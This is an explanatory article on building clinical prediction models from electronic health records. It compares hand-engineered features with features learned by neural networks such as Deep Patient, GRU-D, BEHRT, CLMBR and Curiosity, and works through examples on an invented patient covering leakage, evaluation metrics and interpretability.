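# Learned and hand-built features in clinical prediction, and whether clinicians can interpret what a network learns

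## How are clinical prediction models built by hand?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of some event, such as death during a hospital stay or a first diagnosis of dementia within five years. Doctors used such models long before deep learning. The Framingham Risk Score, which dates from the late 1990s, estimates a person's chance of heart disease over ten years, and CURB-65, a score for pneumonia, needs only five facts. For most of this history, experts chose the facts and decided how to turn each one into a number. More recently, researchers have trained deep neural networks, which stack many layers of simple arithmetic units, to work out their own numbers from the raw record. Critics object that clinicians cannot interpret those numbers. Both sides use the experts' method as their standard of comparison.

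### What a health record contains

An electronic health record (EHR) is the large collection of dated diagnoses, test results, drugs, procedures, measurements and notes that a health system stores for a patient. For *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on records from two American university hospitals. The average patient's record held 137,882 data points at admission and 216,744 at discharge.

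Staff enter data in health records to treat patients and bill for the treatment, and most of the difficulties for a modeller follow from that. Karami, Atienza and colleagues (2026) point out in *FeatEHR-LLM* that the gaps in a record reflect clinical judgement, because a laboratory measures something only when a doctor orders the test. When Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, tabulated 181 laboratory tests and vital signs hourly for 21,877 stays in the intensive care unit (ICU) of one Boston hospital, more than 90% of the cells were empty.

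Medical codes are another difficulty. Rajkomar and colleagues counted about 14,025 possible diagnosis codes in the American billing system of the time. LOINC, an international standard for laboratory tests, has more than 104,000 codes according to *LOINC implementation approaches in academic medical research centers*, but each laboratory has its own local codes, which someone has to match to the standard. In an example from the documentation of *lab*, a software package for this job, local item 50912, "Creatinine", becomes LOINC 2160-0. Even with the standard, hospitals can record the same test differently. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records* describes German university hospitals that could choose among many LOINC codes for creatinine alone, and that wrote its unit variously as "mg/dL", "mg / dL" and "mg dL^−1". Codes can also change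 within one hospital. When the Boston hospital replaced its ICU software in 2008, the code for heart rate went from 211 to 220045.

### From the record to a row of numbers

Suppose a patient enters hospital at 08:00 on a Monday. Blood tests at 08:00 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday show creatinine levels of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.9 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so a rise suggests that they are failing. On Tuesday evening a doctor orders an antibiotic. Early on Wednesday a nurse writes that the patient is drowsy and has passed little urine. At noon on Wednesday the hospital wants to know the risk that the patient will die before discharge.

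A feature is a number that summarises something about the patient and is either given to a prediction model or computed inside it. In manual feature engineering, people use their judgement to choose, clean and compute the model's input features. They first decide which patients to include and when the prediction happens. *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction* (John, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a common layout in which each person gets an index date, the 365 days before it supply the inputs, and the model predicts whether the disease will appear in a fixed period after it (1,825 days for dementia). Hospital models use the same layout with periods of hours.

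The inputs to a prediction model must be available at the time of prediction, and so must the information used to select patients. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) warns against using discharge codes to select a group such as cardiac patients, because coders usually assign those codes after the patient has left. Even careful designs do not always follow this rule. Nestor and colleagues predicted death from the first 24 hours in intensive care and included only stays of at least 36 hours. This prevented easy predictions about patients close to death from inflating the model's score, but at hour 24 nobody knows which patients will still be there at hour 36.

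The variables usually come from the medical literature and the clinicians on the team. To predict death, Rajkomar and colleagues built a conventional comparison model from four vital signs and 24 common laboratory tests. Getting variables from written notes takes far more work. *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction* (Wang, Vallon and colleagues, 2025) describes how oncologists and data scientists at Stanford spent about a year defining features of prostate cancer and extracting them for 147 patients. Some biopsy reports gave the share of a tissue sample that contained cancer, but others gave only lengths in centimetres or millimetres, so someone had to calculate the share. A small team modelling the invented patient would probably use the creatinine results and the antibiotic order but not the nurse's note.

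Cleaning comes next, or at the same time. Many countries report creatinine in micromoles per litre, where 1.9 mg/dL becomes 168, and a table that mixes the two units is useless. Impossible values need a rule too, but the rule is not always obvious. Albu and colleagues mention that a heart rate of 0 can mean a cardiac arrest or mark an admission with no real patient behind it. They advise against correcting errors one by one, because software on the ward cannot repeat such corrections and the model would train on cleaner data than it runs on. Cleaning also merges codes that mean the same thing. Clinical experts sorted Nestor and colleagues' 181 items into 68 concepts, combining the two heart-rate codes into one concept and three kinds of glucose measurement into another.

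In an hourly table from Monday morning to Wednesday noon, the invented patient's creatinine row has three filled cells out of about fifty. Nestor and colleagues filled such gaps by carrying the last value forward. For each hour, they also recorded whether anyone took a measurement and the time since the last one. The entries for 07:00 on Wednesday would be 1.1, no, and 23 hours. Other teams fill gaps differently, and *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* describes such choices as sometimes "seemingly arbitrary".

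Most conventional models need the same number of inputs for every patient, but patients have different numbers of tests, so the modeller summarises each series over windows of time. *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) used 143 hand-built features, including first and last values, extremes and the slope of a fitted line. *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (2017) took 17 variables, divided each series into seven overlapping stretches and computed six statistics on each, giving 714 features. Five features are enough for the invented patient: the latest creatinine (1.9), the highest (1.9), the slope, the number of tests (3) and whether a doctor has ordered an antibiotic (1 for yes). The slope of a straight line fitted to the three evenly spaced tests is (1.9 − 1.0) / 2, or 0.45 mg/dL per day.

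Finally, the modeller removes some features. The *MIMIC-Extract* (2019) software, written for the same Boston data, drops tests and vital signs that are missing too often. Some kinds of regression select features automatically, using a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. Checking the remaining features can expose mistakes. If a history of bloodstream infection turns out to be the strongest predictor of bloodstream infection, Albu and colleagues suggest checking whether the current infection has been recorded in the history. This fault is called leakage, which means that the inputs contain information that would not exist at the time of prediction or that already reveals the outcome.

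### From five features to a risk

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. Training on past patients sets the weights. The patient and the weights below are invented.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.14 |
| Highest creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
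| Slope (mg/dL per day) | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Number of tests | 3 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Antibiotic ordered | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Constant | | | −5.00 |
| Sum | | | −1.85 |

The conversion is risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)). Here that gives 1 / (1 + e^1.85) = 1 / 7.36, or 13.6%.

The same patient shows how leakage happens. Suppose the laboratory reports Wednesday's result at 09:30, and the model runs at 09:00. Only two results are available, so the latest and highest values are both 1.1, the slope is 0.1, the count is 2, and the risk comes to 4.3%. A researcher who files each result under the time of the blood draw will include Wednesday's 1.9 in the 09:00 row, and the model will do better in testing than it could on the ward. Albu and colleagues recommend using the time of the result for a model's inputs and the time of the draw for working out when the outcome occurred.

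Logistic regression can only add up weighted inputs, while boosted trees can also handle thresholds and combinations of inputs. A decision tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the latest creatinine is above 1.5 or whether a doctor has ordered an antibiotic, with a number at the end of each branch. Boosting adds up the numbers from many small trees, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left.

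A neural network instead learns combinations of inputs during training. It has one or more hidden layers of units between the inputs and the output. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The next layer then uses the results as its inputs. One unit might have a high output only when creatinine is rising and there is an antibiotic order. That unit is a learned feature because training set its weights, and no one specified or named it. A model can use both learned and hand-built features. *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks* also fed its 143 hand-built features into a network with three hidden layers of 300 units each.

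### Measuring how good the predictions are

The usual measure of performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Nestor and colleagues found that after the 2008 software change, one of their models for predicting death lost as much as 0.29 of AUROC when it used the raw codes, close to the whole difference between a good model and guessing. The loss was 0.06 when the model used the experts' 68 concepts.

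AUROC can make a model look better than it is when the outcome is rare. In Rajkomar and colleagues' data, 2.3% of hospital stays ended in death. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of those deaths and goes off wrongly for only 10% of survivors. Among 1,000 patients, it goes off for about 18 who die and 98 who live, so about five alarms in six are false even though both rates sound respectable. The precision-recall curve shows this problem because it plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of cases caught. AUPRC is the area under that curve. However, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends AUROC and calls AUPRC inadvisable, because AUPRC goes beyond statistics to assess usefulness but violates the principles of decision analysis.

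Neither measure reflects calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the observed rates of the outcome. For example, among patients given a risk of about 14%, about 14 in 100 should have the outcome. Halving every predicted risk would ruin a model's calibration without changing its AUROC.

### How much work, and how many variables

Before deep learning, models used very little of the record. Rajkomar and colleagues cite a systematic review of 107 studies published from 2009 to 2014, which found that EHR models used a median of only 27 variables. In 37 of the studies, the models used changes in a patient's data over time.

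The other often-cited number is that data preparation takes 80% of the effort in an analysis. Rajkomar and colleagues call this "widely held", and it traces back to two press articles. The New York Times in 2014 gave a range of 50 to 80 percent, based on interviews and expert estimates. Forbes in 2016 reported a survey of about 80 data scientists by CrowdFlower, a company that sells data cleaning. ADTmag's *Data Scientists Love Jobs, Dislike What They Do Most* (2016) correctly reports that 60% of respondents spent most of their time cleaning data and 19% spent most of it collecting data. The Forbes article, as quoted by Angela Guess on the site Dataversity, treated these shares of respondents as shares of working time and added them to get "around 80%".

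That misreads the survey, because a person whose biggest single task is cleaning may still spend only a third of the week on it. The blog post *Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data* (2020) compares this survey with others, including Kaggle's from 2018, in which respondents put gathering data at about 11% of a project and cleaning at 15%. None of these surveys was specifically about hospitals. Albu and colleagues give a more relevant estimate of up to three months for a whole team, which they say depends heavily on the team's experience and the maturity of its software.

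Building features by hand does take real work, even if the 80% figure is unfounded, and *MedFeat* (2026) notes that conventional models with engineered features remain widely favoured in practice. Language models have begun to do some of this work. Karami and colleagues gave one the names, units and summary statistics of the variables, but no patient records, and had it write short programs that compute features for boosted trees. The resulting models had the highest AUROC on seven of eight prediction tasks, but they were compared only with other automatic methods and four plain statistics per variable, not with features built by a clinical team. Wang and colleagues compared features that a group of language-model agents drew from the notes with features that had taken the oncologists a year to build. The agents' features reached an AUROC of 0.761 and the oncologists' 0.771, but only 11 of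 the 147 patients had a recurrence, so the study could hardly have detected a difference between the two.

### Reading the features and explaining a prediction

People who call hand-built models interpretable may mean that a person can read the features, or that a person can see why the model gave one patient one particular risk. These come apart easily. Anyone can read the programs that Karami and colleagues' language model wrote, but the features then go into a large set of boosted trees, and no one can follow a prediction through all of those by eye. Rajkomar and colleagues had the opposite case. Their network's internal features had no names, yet for a woman with metastatic breast cancer they could highlight the entries in her chart that weighed most in the prediction, including the trade name of a small chest tube. (Whether such highlights can be trusted is a separate problem.)

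The regression with five features does well on both counts, since each feature has a plain meaning and the products in the table add up to the prediction. But it is easy to read too much into those products. The latest and the highest creatinine are the same number in this patient, so weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would give the same 13.6% as weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and a clinician can learn nothing about the kidneys from how the weight is split. The antibiotic adds 0.50 to the sum because doctors order antibiotics for patients who are already ill. Cancelling the order would lower the computed risk to 8.7% without helping the patient.

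## How does a neural network learn features from a patient's record?

In the hand-built model above, the slope of the creatinine results is available only because someone thought to compute it. Rajkomar and colleagues argued in 2018 that deep learning makes most of this work unnecessary. They wrote that investigators "do not generally need to specify which potential predictor variables to consider", or in what combinations, because neural networks learn the important factors and interactions from the data. In *Deep Learning for Electronic Health Records*, a post on Google's research blog, Rajkomar and Oren (2018) said the team had used the records "as-is", without selecting or harmonising variables by hand.

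The features a network learns depend heavily on how the record is represented as input and on the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes. The designs in this section differ mainly in those two things.

### From a record to a risk

Rajkomar and colleagues first converted every entry in the record to FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format for exchanging health data, and sorted each patient's entries by time. They then split the entries into tokens, each a single coded event, value or word that a sequence model can take as input. A drug order became separate tokens for its trade name, generic name and ingredients, and a note became one token per word. FHIR standardises how the data is structured but not which codes it contains, so each hospital's local codes went in unchanged. The network took the whole sequence up to the moment of prediction as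 input, whether it was predicting death or readmission.

This table shows the invented patient as a list of tokens. It mostly follows the scheme of Curiosity, a family of models described below, but adds a few words of the nurse's note, as Rajkomar and colleagues do. The bands and gaps are invented.

| When | Entry in the record | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:00 | Creatinine 1.0 | creatinine; band 6 |
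| Tuesday 08:00 | Creatinine 1.1 | gap of a day; creatinine; band 7 |
| Tuesday evening | Order for ceftriaxone, an antibiotic | gap of half a day; J01; DD; 04 |
| Early Wednesday | Nurse's note | gap of some hours; drowsy; little; urine |
| Wednesday 08:00 | Creatinine 1.9 | gap of some hours; creatinine; band 10 |

Ceftriaxone takes three tokens because the tokenization scheme splits its international code, J01DD04, into a broad group, a subgroup and a substance, so related antibiotics share their first tokens. The token "04" does not identify a drug by itself, because other drug groups use it for other substances, so the network has to combine it with the tokens before it.

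A network computes with numbers, so it stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. This list is the token's embedding. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. To keep it short, suppose that the record has only four tokens and that training has produced these embeddings:

| Token | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
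| Creatinine, normal (Monday) | 0 | 1 |
| Creatinine, normal (Tuesday) | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotic order | 1 | 3 |
| Creatinine, high | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 1 | 2 |

The average, (1, 2), is a very simple patient representation, meaning the full list of learned features that a network computes for a patient. A logistic regression with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 and a constant of −3.15 can turn it into a risk. The sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 − 3.15 = −1.85, which gives a risk of 13.6%, the same as the five hand-built features gave.

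The numbers in the table start out random. For each training patient, the computer compares the predicted risk with what happened and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. If this patient died, training might raise the first coordinate of "creatinine, high" from 3 to 3.4. The average then rises to 1.1 and the predicted risk to 14.2%. After millions of such adjustments, tokens that help predict the outcome have embeddings that raise or lower the predicted risk, though nobody chose what either coordinate should measure.

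Plain averaging ignores the order of the results. If the high creatinine had come on Monday and the normal ones later, the average would be the same, so a recovering patient and a deteriorating one would get the same predicted risk. Most of the designs that follow combine the tokens in better ways.

### Reconstructing the record: Deep Patient

*Deep Patient* (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016), an early and influential design, counted how often each diagnosis, drug, procedure and laboratory test appeared in a patient's record, rather than treating the record as a sequence. It used the records of about 700,000 patients of the Mount Sinai health system in New York. It reduced the notes to 300 topics, which are sets of words that tend to occur together. Each patient became a row of 41,072 numbers between 0 and 1, about 99% of them zero.

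The network was a denoising autoencoder. It compresses a damaged copy of the row into a short code and then tries to rebuild the undamaged row from that code:

code = s(W × damaged row + b)

rebuilt row = s(Wᵀ × code + b′)

Here s is the sigmoid function, the same conversion that turns the sum in a logistic regression into a probability. W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and b and b′ are constants. To damage a row, the computer sets a random share of its entries to zero, as if staff had failed to record them. Training then minimises the reconstruction error, which for one patient is

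error = −Σ [x log x̂ + (1 − x) log(1 − x̂)]

where x is an entry in the undamaged row, x̂ is the rebuilt entry, and the sum runs over all entries. Suppose a patient's row includes diabetes, several blood sugar tests and the diabetes drug metformin, and the damage removes the metformin. The error is smaller if the rebuilt row has metformin anyway. That requires hidden units whose output depends on the diagnosis and the tests, which accompany the drug in other patients. Outcomes such as death or a future diagnosis play no part.

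Miotto and colleagues trained three of these autoencoders one after another, each with 500 hidden units. Each one after the first took the previous one's code as input. The 500 outputs of the last one are the learned features. The researchers then trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on a separate set of 200,000 patients to predict 78 diseases from those features.

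The first layer alone has about 20 million weights (41,072 inputs times 500 units), and each final feature depends on all the inputs through three layers of such sums. For the invented patient, however, the network gets less information than the regression did. The row holds counts, so three creatinine tests are entered as a 3 (before scaling) whether the results were rising, falling or flat. Only two of the five hand-built features, the number of tests and the antibiotic order, have a counterpart in the input.

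### Measurements with gaps: GRU-D

Recurrent networks keep the order of events. They process a record one time step at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, started from a common type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU). If x holds the current measurements and h the previous hidden state, a GRU computes:

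reset gate: r = s(W₁x + U₁h + b₁)

update gate: z = s(W₂x + U₂h + b₂)

candidate: c = tanh(W₃x + U₃(r ⊙ h) + b₃)

new state: (1 − z) ⊙ h + z ⊙ c

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and tanh maps any number to the range −1 to 1. Both gates take values between 0 and 1. The reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. An update gate near 0 leaves the old number in the hidden state almost unchanged, and one near 1 replaces it with the candidate. A hidden unit can therefore keep the effect of a high creatinine result for many hours without another test.

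An ordinary GRU needs a value for every variable at every step. Carrying the last value forward supplies one, but the network then has no way to separate a fresh measurement from an old one. Che and colleagues' version, GRU-D, adds a decay. They reasoned that the body tends to return to its usual state and that an old measurement tells less and less about the present. For each variable, GRU-D computes

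decay = exp(−max(0, w × time since last measurement + b))

value used = decay × last value + (1 − decay) × average value

The network learns w and b along with its other weights, and the average comes from the training patients. At 07:00 on Wednesday, the invented patient's last creatinine result was 1.1, from 23 hours earlier. Suppose the average is 1.3 and the network has learned w = 0.03 per hour and b = 0. The decay is then e^(−0.69), or about 0.5, and the network uses 1.2, whereas carrying the last result forward would give 1.1. At noon, four hours after the result of 1.9, the decay is 0.89 and the network uses 1.83.

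GRU-D also multiplies the hidden state by a separate decay factor before each update. It feeds both gates and the candidate state a list of ones and zeros that marks which variables staff measured at that step.

The learned features are in the hidden state at the last step, and a final layer turns them into a probability. Unlike Deep Patient, GRU-D is trained to predict an outcome, such as death or a diagnosis, so that outcome shapes the features from the start. The numbers in the hidden state have no clinical units, but a clinician can interpret some of what GRU-D learns. For example, a decay rate of 0.03 per hour for creatinine means that half of a result's distance from the average fades in about 23 hours, which a clinician could judge as too fast or too slow.

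Rajkomar and colleagues trained three types of model for each task and moment of prediction and combined their outputs, so no single list of features represents the patient. The first was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates similar to a GRU's. The second was a network based on attention, an operation explained below. The third combined a neural network with boosted decision stumps, which are trees with a single question, here based on time.

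They also trained a separate network for each hospital, which let them avoid harmonising the codes. If the two hospitals record creatinine under different local codes, each network learns an embedding for its own hospital's token. They acknowledged that this makes a network trained at one hospital harder to transfer to the other.

### Predicting hidden and future events: BEHRT and CLMBR

A network trained to predict a rare outcome may have few examples to learn from at a single hospital. Pretraining avoids this problem by first training the network on a task whose answers are already in every patient's record. Deep Patient's reconstruction task is one example. Later models used tasks from language modelling, with medical codes in place of words.

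In *BEHRT*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2020) used the general-practice and hospital records of 1.6 million people in the United Kingdom. They reduced each record to a sequence of diagnoses from a list of 301, with the patient's age at each. They left out drugs and laboratory values, so the invented patient's creatinine would not appear. The starting vector for each diagnosis is the sum of four embeddings of 288 numbers each: one for the disease, one for the patient's age, one for the position of the visit in the sequence, and one for a marker that alternates between A and B from one visit to the next.

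BEHRT is a transformer, a network that updates the vectors of all the tokens together by means of attention. From each token's vector, the network computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying it with three tables of learned weights. The score between token i and token j is the query of i multiplied entry by entry with the key of j and added up, then divided by the square root of their length. The scores become weights:

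weight(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / Σₖ e^score(i, k)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results, and processes the sum further to get the new vector for token i. In the invented patient's sequence, the vector for "04" could in this way incorporate information from J01 and DD and come to represent ceftriaxone. BEHRT runs twelve of these operations in parallel in each of six layers, so the final vector for one diagnosis depends on all the others in the record, earlier and later.

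To pretrain BEHRT, Li and colleagues replaced 12% of the diagnoses with a blank token and another 1.5% with a random disease, then trained the network to predict the originals from the rest of the sequence. The usual loss for this is −log(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the right disease. If the hidden diagnosis is diabetes, the loss is 1.61 when the network gives diabetes a probability of 0.2, and 0.22 when it gives 0.8. Afterwards they added a new output layer and continued training all the weights to predict the diagnoses at the next visit or in the next 6 or 12 months. The vectors that enter the output layer are BEHRT's learned features, though training on a new task changes them somewhat.

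Another approach is to predict only forwards in time. Steinberg, Jung and colleagues (2020) did this with CLMBR (clinical language model based representations) in *Language Models Are An Effective Representation Learning Technique*. They treated the records of 3.4 million Stanford patients as sequences of days, each containing a set of codes for diagnoses, procedures, drug orders and test orders. CLMBR averages the embeddings of each day's codes and attaches a few numbers for the patient's age and the time since the previous day. The result goes into a GRU, and a final linear layer turns its output into a patient representation of 400 or 800 numbers.

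The training task is to predict the codes of the next day:

P(next day | earlier days) = Π p(c) for codes that occur × Π (1 − p(c)) for codes that do not

To get the probability p(c) of a code, the model multiplies the patient representation entry by entry with that code's embedding, adds up the products, and applies the sigmoid function. Suppose the only two codes are a creatinine test, with a probability of 0.9, and dialysis, with a probability of 0.2. The probability that the next day includes the test but no dialysis is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. This calculation assumes that codes are independent given the patient's history, which is wrong because codes from the same visit tend to occur together. Steinberg and colleagues knew this and reported that the method worked well anyway.

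After pretraining, they froze the network and gave its patient representations to a logistic regression or boosted trees for each outcome. These representations directly replace the modeller's row of features, and one pretrained network can serve any number of tasks. The original CLMBR used no measured values, so its input would show that the invented patient had a creatinine test on three consecutive days but not the results. The name now refers to a transformer. Wornow and Steinberg (2023), in *EHRSHOT*, released a version with 141 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), pretrained on 2.57 million patients.

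### Simulating the future: Curiosity

A network that can predict the next event in a patient's record can also generate a timeline by adding each predicted event to the record and predicting again. *Medical world models* (2026), a review, traces this idea from Doctor AI, which predicted the codes of a patient's next visit, to later models that generate whole timelines. *Foresight* (2022), an early example of these later models, included medical concepts that software had extracted from written notes.

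The largest such models come from the American health-records company Epic. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) call them Comet in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, and CoMET (Cosmos Medical Event Transformer) in another version of the paper. Epic now calls them Curiosity. Waxler and colleagues trained and tested them on data from Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records from 310 health systems. They included only adults with at least two face-to-face visits within two years, which left 118 million patients and 151 billion tokens. The vocabulary had 7,105 tokens for diagnoses, drugs, procedures, test results, visits and stretches of time, but none for notes or vital signs.

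Curiosity is a transformer in which each token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones. At every position it computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and the loss is −log of the probability it gave the actual next token. The largest of the first models had a billion parameters and vectors of 2,048 numbers.

Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, describe a successor with 4.3 billion parameters and 14,704 tokens. It adds children and some vital signs, and its input can be twice as long, at 16,384 tokens. Several changes deal with problems that the invented patient would have run into:

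- The first models had no token for death, so they could not have predicted this patient's death. The successor has one.
- The first models placed a test result at the time of the blood draw, as the table of tokens above does. Waxler and colleagues warned that this needs care, because it can cause leakage. The successor puts a marker at the draw and the value at the time of the result.
- The first models sorted results into ten bands with equal numbers of results. If a tenth of all creatinine results are above 1.8, then 1.9 and 8.0 produce the same token. The successor has 30 bands, spaced so that the top tenth of results falls into about nine of them.

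To handle different units, the developers also set the band limits separately for each unit but use the same tokens, so 1.9 mg/dL and 168 micromoles per litre should fall in the same or nearly the same band.

To get a risk from Curiosity, researchers simulate the patient's future many times. The computer picks the next token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats, typically for up to 2,000 tokens. Tokens for stretches of time move the clock forward. Each stands for a range, and the clock advances by the square root of the shortest time multiplied by the longest, so a token for "1–5 minutes" adds about 2.2 minutes. The risk of an event within a given period is then

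risk = simulations with the event in the period / (simulations with the event in the period + simulations that reach the end of the period without it)

Suppose 25 simulations start from the invented patient's record at noon on Wednesday, to estimate the risk of death within 30 days. Three contain a death, 19 reach day 30 without one, and three run out of tokens before either happens. Leaving out the unfinished simulations gives an estimated risk of 3 / 22, or 13.6%. If all three unfinished simulations had reached day 30 without a death, the estimate would be 12%, and if all three had ended in death, it would be 24%. Simulations with many hospital events use up their tokens fastest, so the unfinished ones may well be those in which the patient is sickest. Waxler and colleagues say that future models should always reach the end of the period.

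Chance also affects the estimated risk. With 22 usable simulations, an estimate of 13.6% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the smallest possible estimate above zero is 4.5%. This is a serious limit for diseases that fewer than 1.5% of patients develop. Waxler and colleagues found that performance improved with more simulations and began to level off at around 64, and that the number mattered most for rare diseases. The computation required rises in proportion to the number of simulations.

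The developers count the simulations as a form of interpretability, because a clinician can go through one and see which events lead up to a death. The other designs output only a probability. But a simulated timeline shows what might happen next, not which parts of the patient's history made the network give those events a high probability. The timeline also simulates the patient's record, and *Medical world models* points out that the recorded future is not purely biological. Even the death token represents only a recorded death. When someone dies at home, the health system may never hear of it, and that person's training sequence then ends in tokens for empty six-month periods, as it does for a healthy person who stays away.

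Developers check whether simulated records are realistic by comparing how often each event occurs in them and in the patients' actual futures. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026), which studies a similar transformer, reports correlations above 0.98 between simulated and actual rates of diagnoses, drug orders and laboratory tests. This is a weak test of accuracy for individual patients, because a simulator could match the overall rates and still assign events to the wrong people.

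### Why a single coordinate usually has no name

In each of these networks, a list of numbers takes the place of the modeller's row of features. The list is the output of the third layer in Deep Patient, the hidden state in GRU-D, the output of the linear layer in CLMBR, and the vectors that pass from layer to layer in BEHRT and Curiosity. Trying to interpret such a list by working out what each number measures usually fails.

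The features are distributed, meaning that each medical fact affects many coordinates and each coordinate responds to many facts. Miotto and colleagues described their patient representation this way and hoped that it would capture the main ways in which patients differ. Networks usually have too few coordinates to give each fact its own. BEHRT represents 301 diseases with vectors of 288 numbers, and CLMBR represents 21,664 codes with vectors of 400 or 800.

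The other reason is that a representation can often be rotated without changing the predictions. In the small example, the predictions stay the same if we replace each embedding (a, b) with (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b), which rotates it by about 53 degrees, and rotate the weights of the logistic regression in the same way.

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, normal | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
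| Antibiotic order | (1, 3) | (−1.8, 2.6) |
| Creatinine, high | (3, 3) | (−0.6, 4.2) |
| Patient representation | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Weights | (0.5, 0.4) | (−0.02, 0.64) |
| Contributions to the sum | 0.50 and 0.80 | 0.02 and 1.28 |
| Risk | 13.6% | 13.6% |

Every patient has the same risk in both versions, so no data can show which is right. But someone who inspects the coordinates would conclude that the first coordinate matters a good deal in the original version and hardly at all after the rotation.

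CLMBR computes its probabilities by multiplying the patient representation with the code embeddings and adding up the products, so rotating both in the same way leaves every probability unchanged. The weights into and out of the GRU can be adjusted to match. The sigmoid units in Deep Patient and the gates in a GRU act on each number separately, so a rotation there would change the results, and transformers also have some steps of this kind. A random forest would also give different answers after a rotation, since each of its splits uses one coordinate. Even in networks with such steps, the order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so swapping unit 12 with unit 300, along with all their weights, doesn't change the output.

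Two training runs on the same records will generally produce different coordinates. Li and colleagues started the disease, age and visit embeddings from random numbers, and Waxler and colleagues started the whole network that way. The training objective does not favour one rotation or ordering of the coordinates over another that predicts equally well, so the random start largely decides which one the network learns. If a researcher found that coordinate 57 tracked kidney function, the finding would probably not hold after retraining.

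Rotating vectors does not change the angles or distances between them. In the table, the angle between "antibiotic order" and "creatinine, high" is the same in both columns. Li and colleagues therefore judged BEHRT's embeddings by their neighbours. For each of the 87 most common diseases, they listed the ten diseases whose embeddings had the most similar direction. These lists overlapped by about 76% with a clinical researcher's, though the researcher rated some of the pairings as poor. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, diseases that only women get lay far from diseases that only men get, although the patient's sex was not an input and no single coordinate of the 288 had to represent it.

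## Which manual decisions remain when features are learned?

Before a network can learn features, people have to decide which patients to train it on, what outcome to predict and when, and how to turn each record into tokens. Teams that build features by hand also have to make the decisions about patients, outcomes and timing. The decisions about tokens largely replace the work of choosing and summarising variables, and researchers have recently begun to measure how much they matter.

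### Patients and outcomes

Rajkomar and colleagues included only adults who stayed in hospital for at least 24 hours, so that their predictions at different times would cover the same patients. This rule depends on information that is not available at admission. They avoided using such information to exclude patients who left against medical advice. Studies of readmission usually drop these patients, but Rajkomar and colleagues kept them because nobody could tell who would leave this way when a model made predictions early in the stay.

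Death was easy to define because the record gives a discharge status. Readmission was harder because there is no standard definition of an "unplanned" readmission. The researchers modified the US Medicare agency's definition and counted only returns to the same institution. A patient who goes to a different hospital a week later therefore counts as not readmitted, and the network learns features that fit that label.

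*A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 14 prediction tasks. For each disease, the benchmark includes only patients whose earlier diagnoses put them at risk of it. This makes the task harder, because ranking someone with heart disease above a healthy student no longer raises a model's score.

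An outcome can also overlap with the inputs. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease partly from creatinine. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) reports accuracies of 92.5% to 97.5% for models without the measurements that define the disease, and 98.75% to 100% for models with them, which only have to reconstruct the diagnostic rule. Outcomes that come from treatment have a different problem, as *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) shows with the time of the first antibiotic. A network trained to predict that time learns when doctors act on a suspected infection, which may be hours after the infection begins.

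### When the prediction happens

One blood test filed under the wrong time was enough to cause leakage in the invented patient's record. Billing codes cause it on a larger scale, because coders finalise them after discharge. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on only the diagnosis codes of 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database from the same Boston hospital that Nestor and colleagues studied. A logistic regression predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.976, and the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among its strongest predictors. The database's documentation warns against this use of the codes, but 37 of the 92 studies of same-admission outcomes that the team reviewed used them as inputs.

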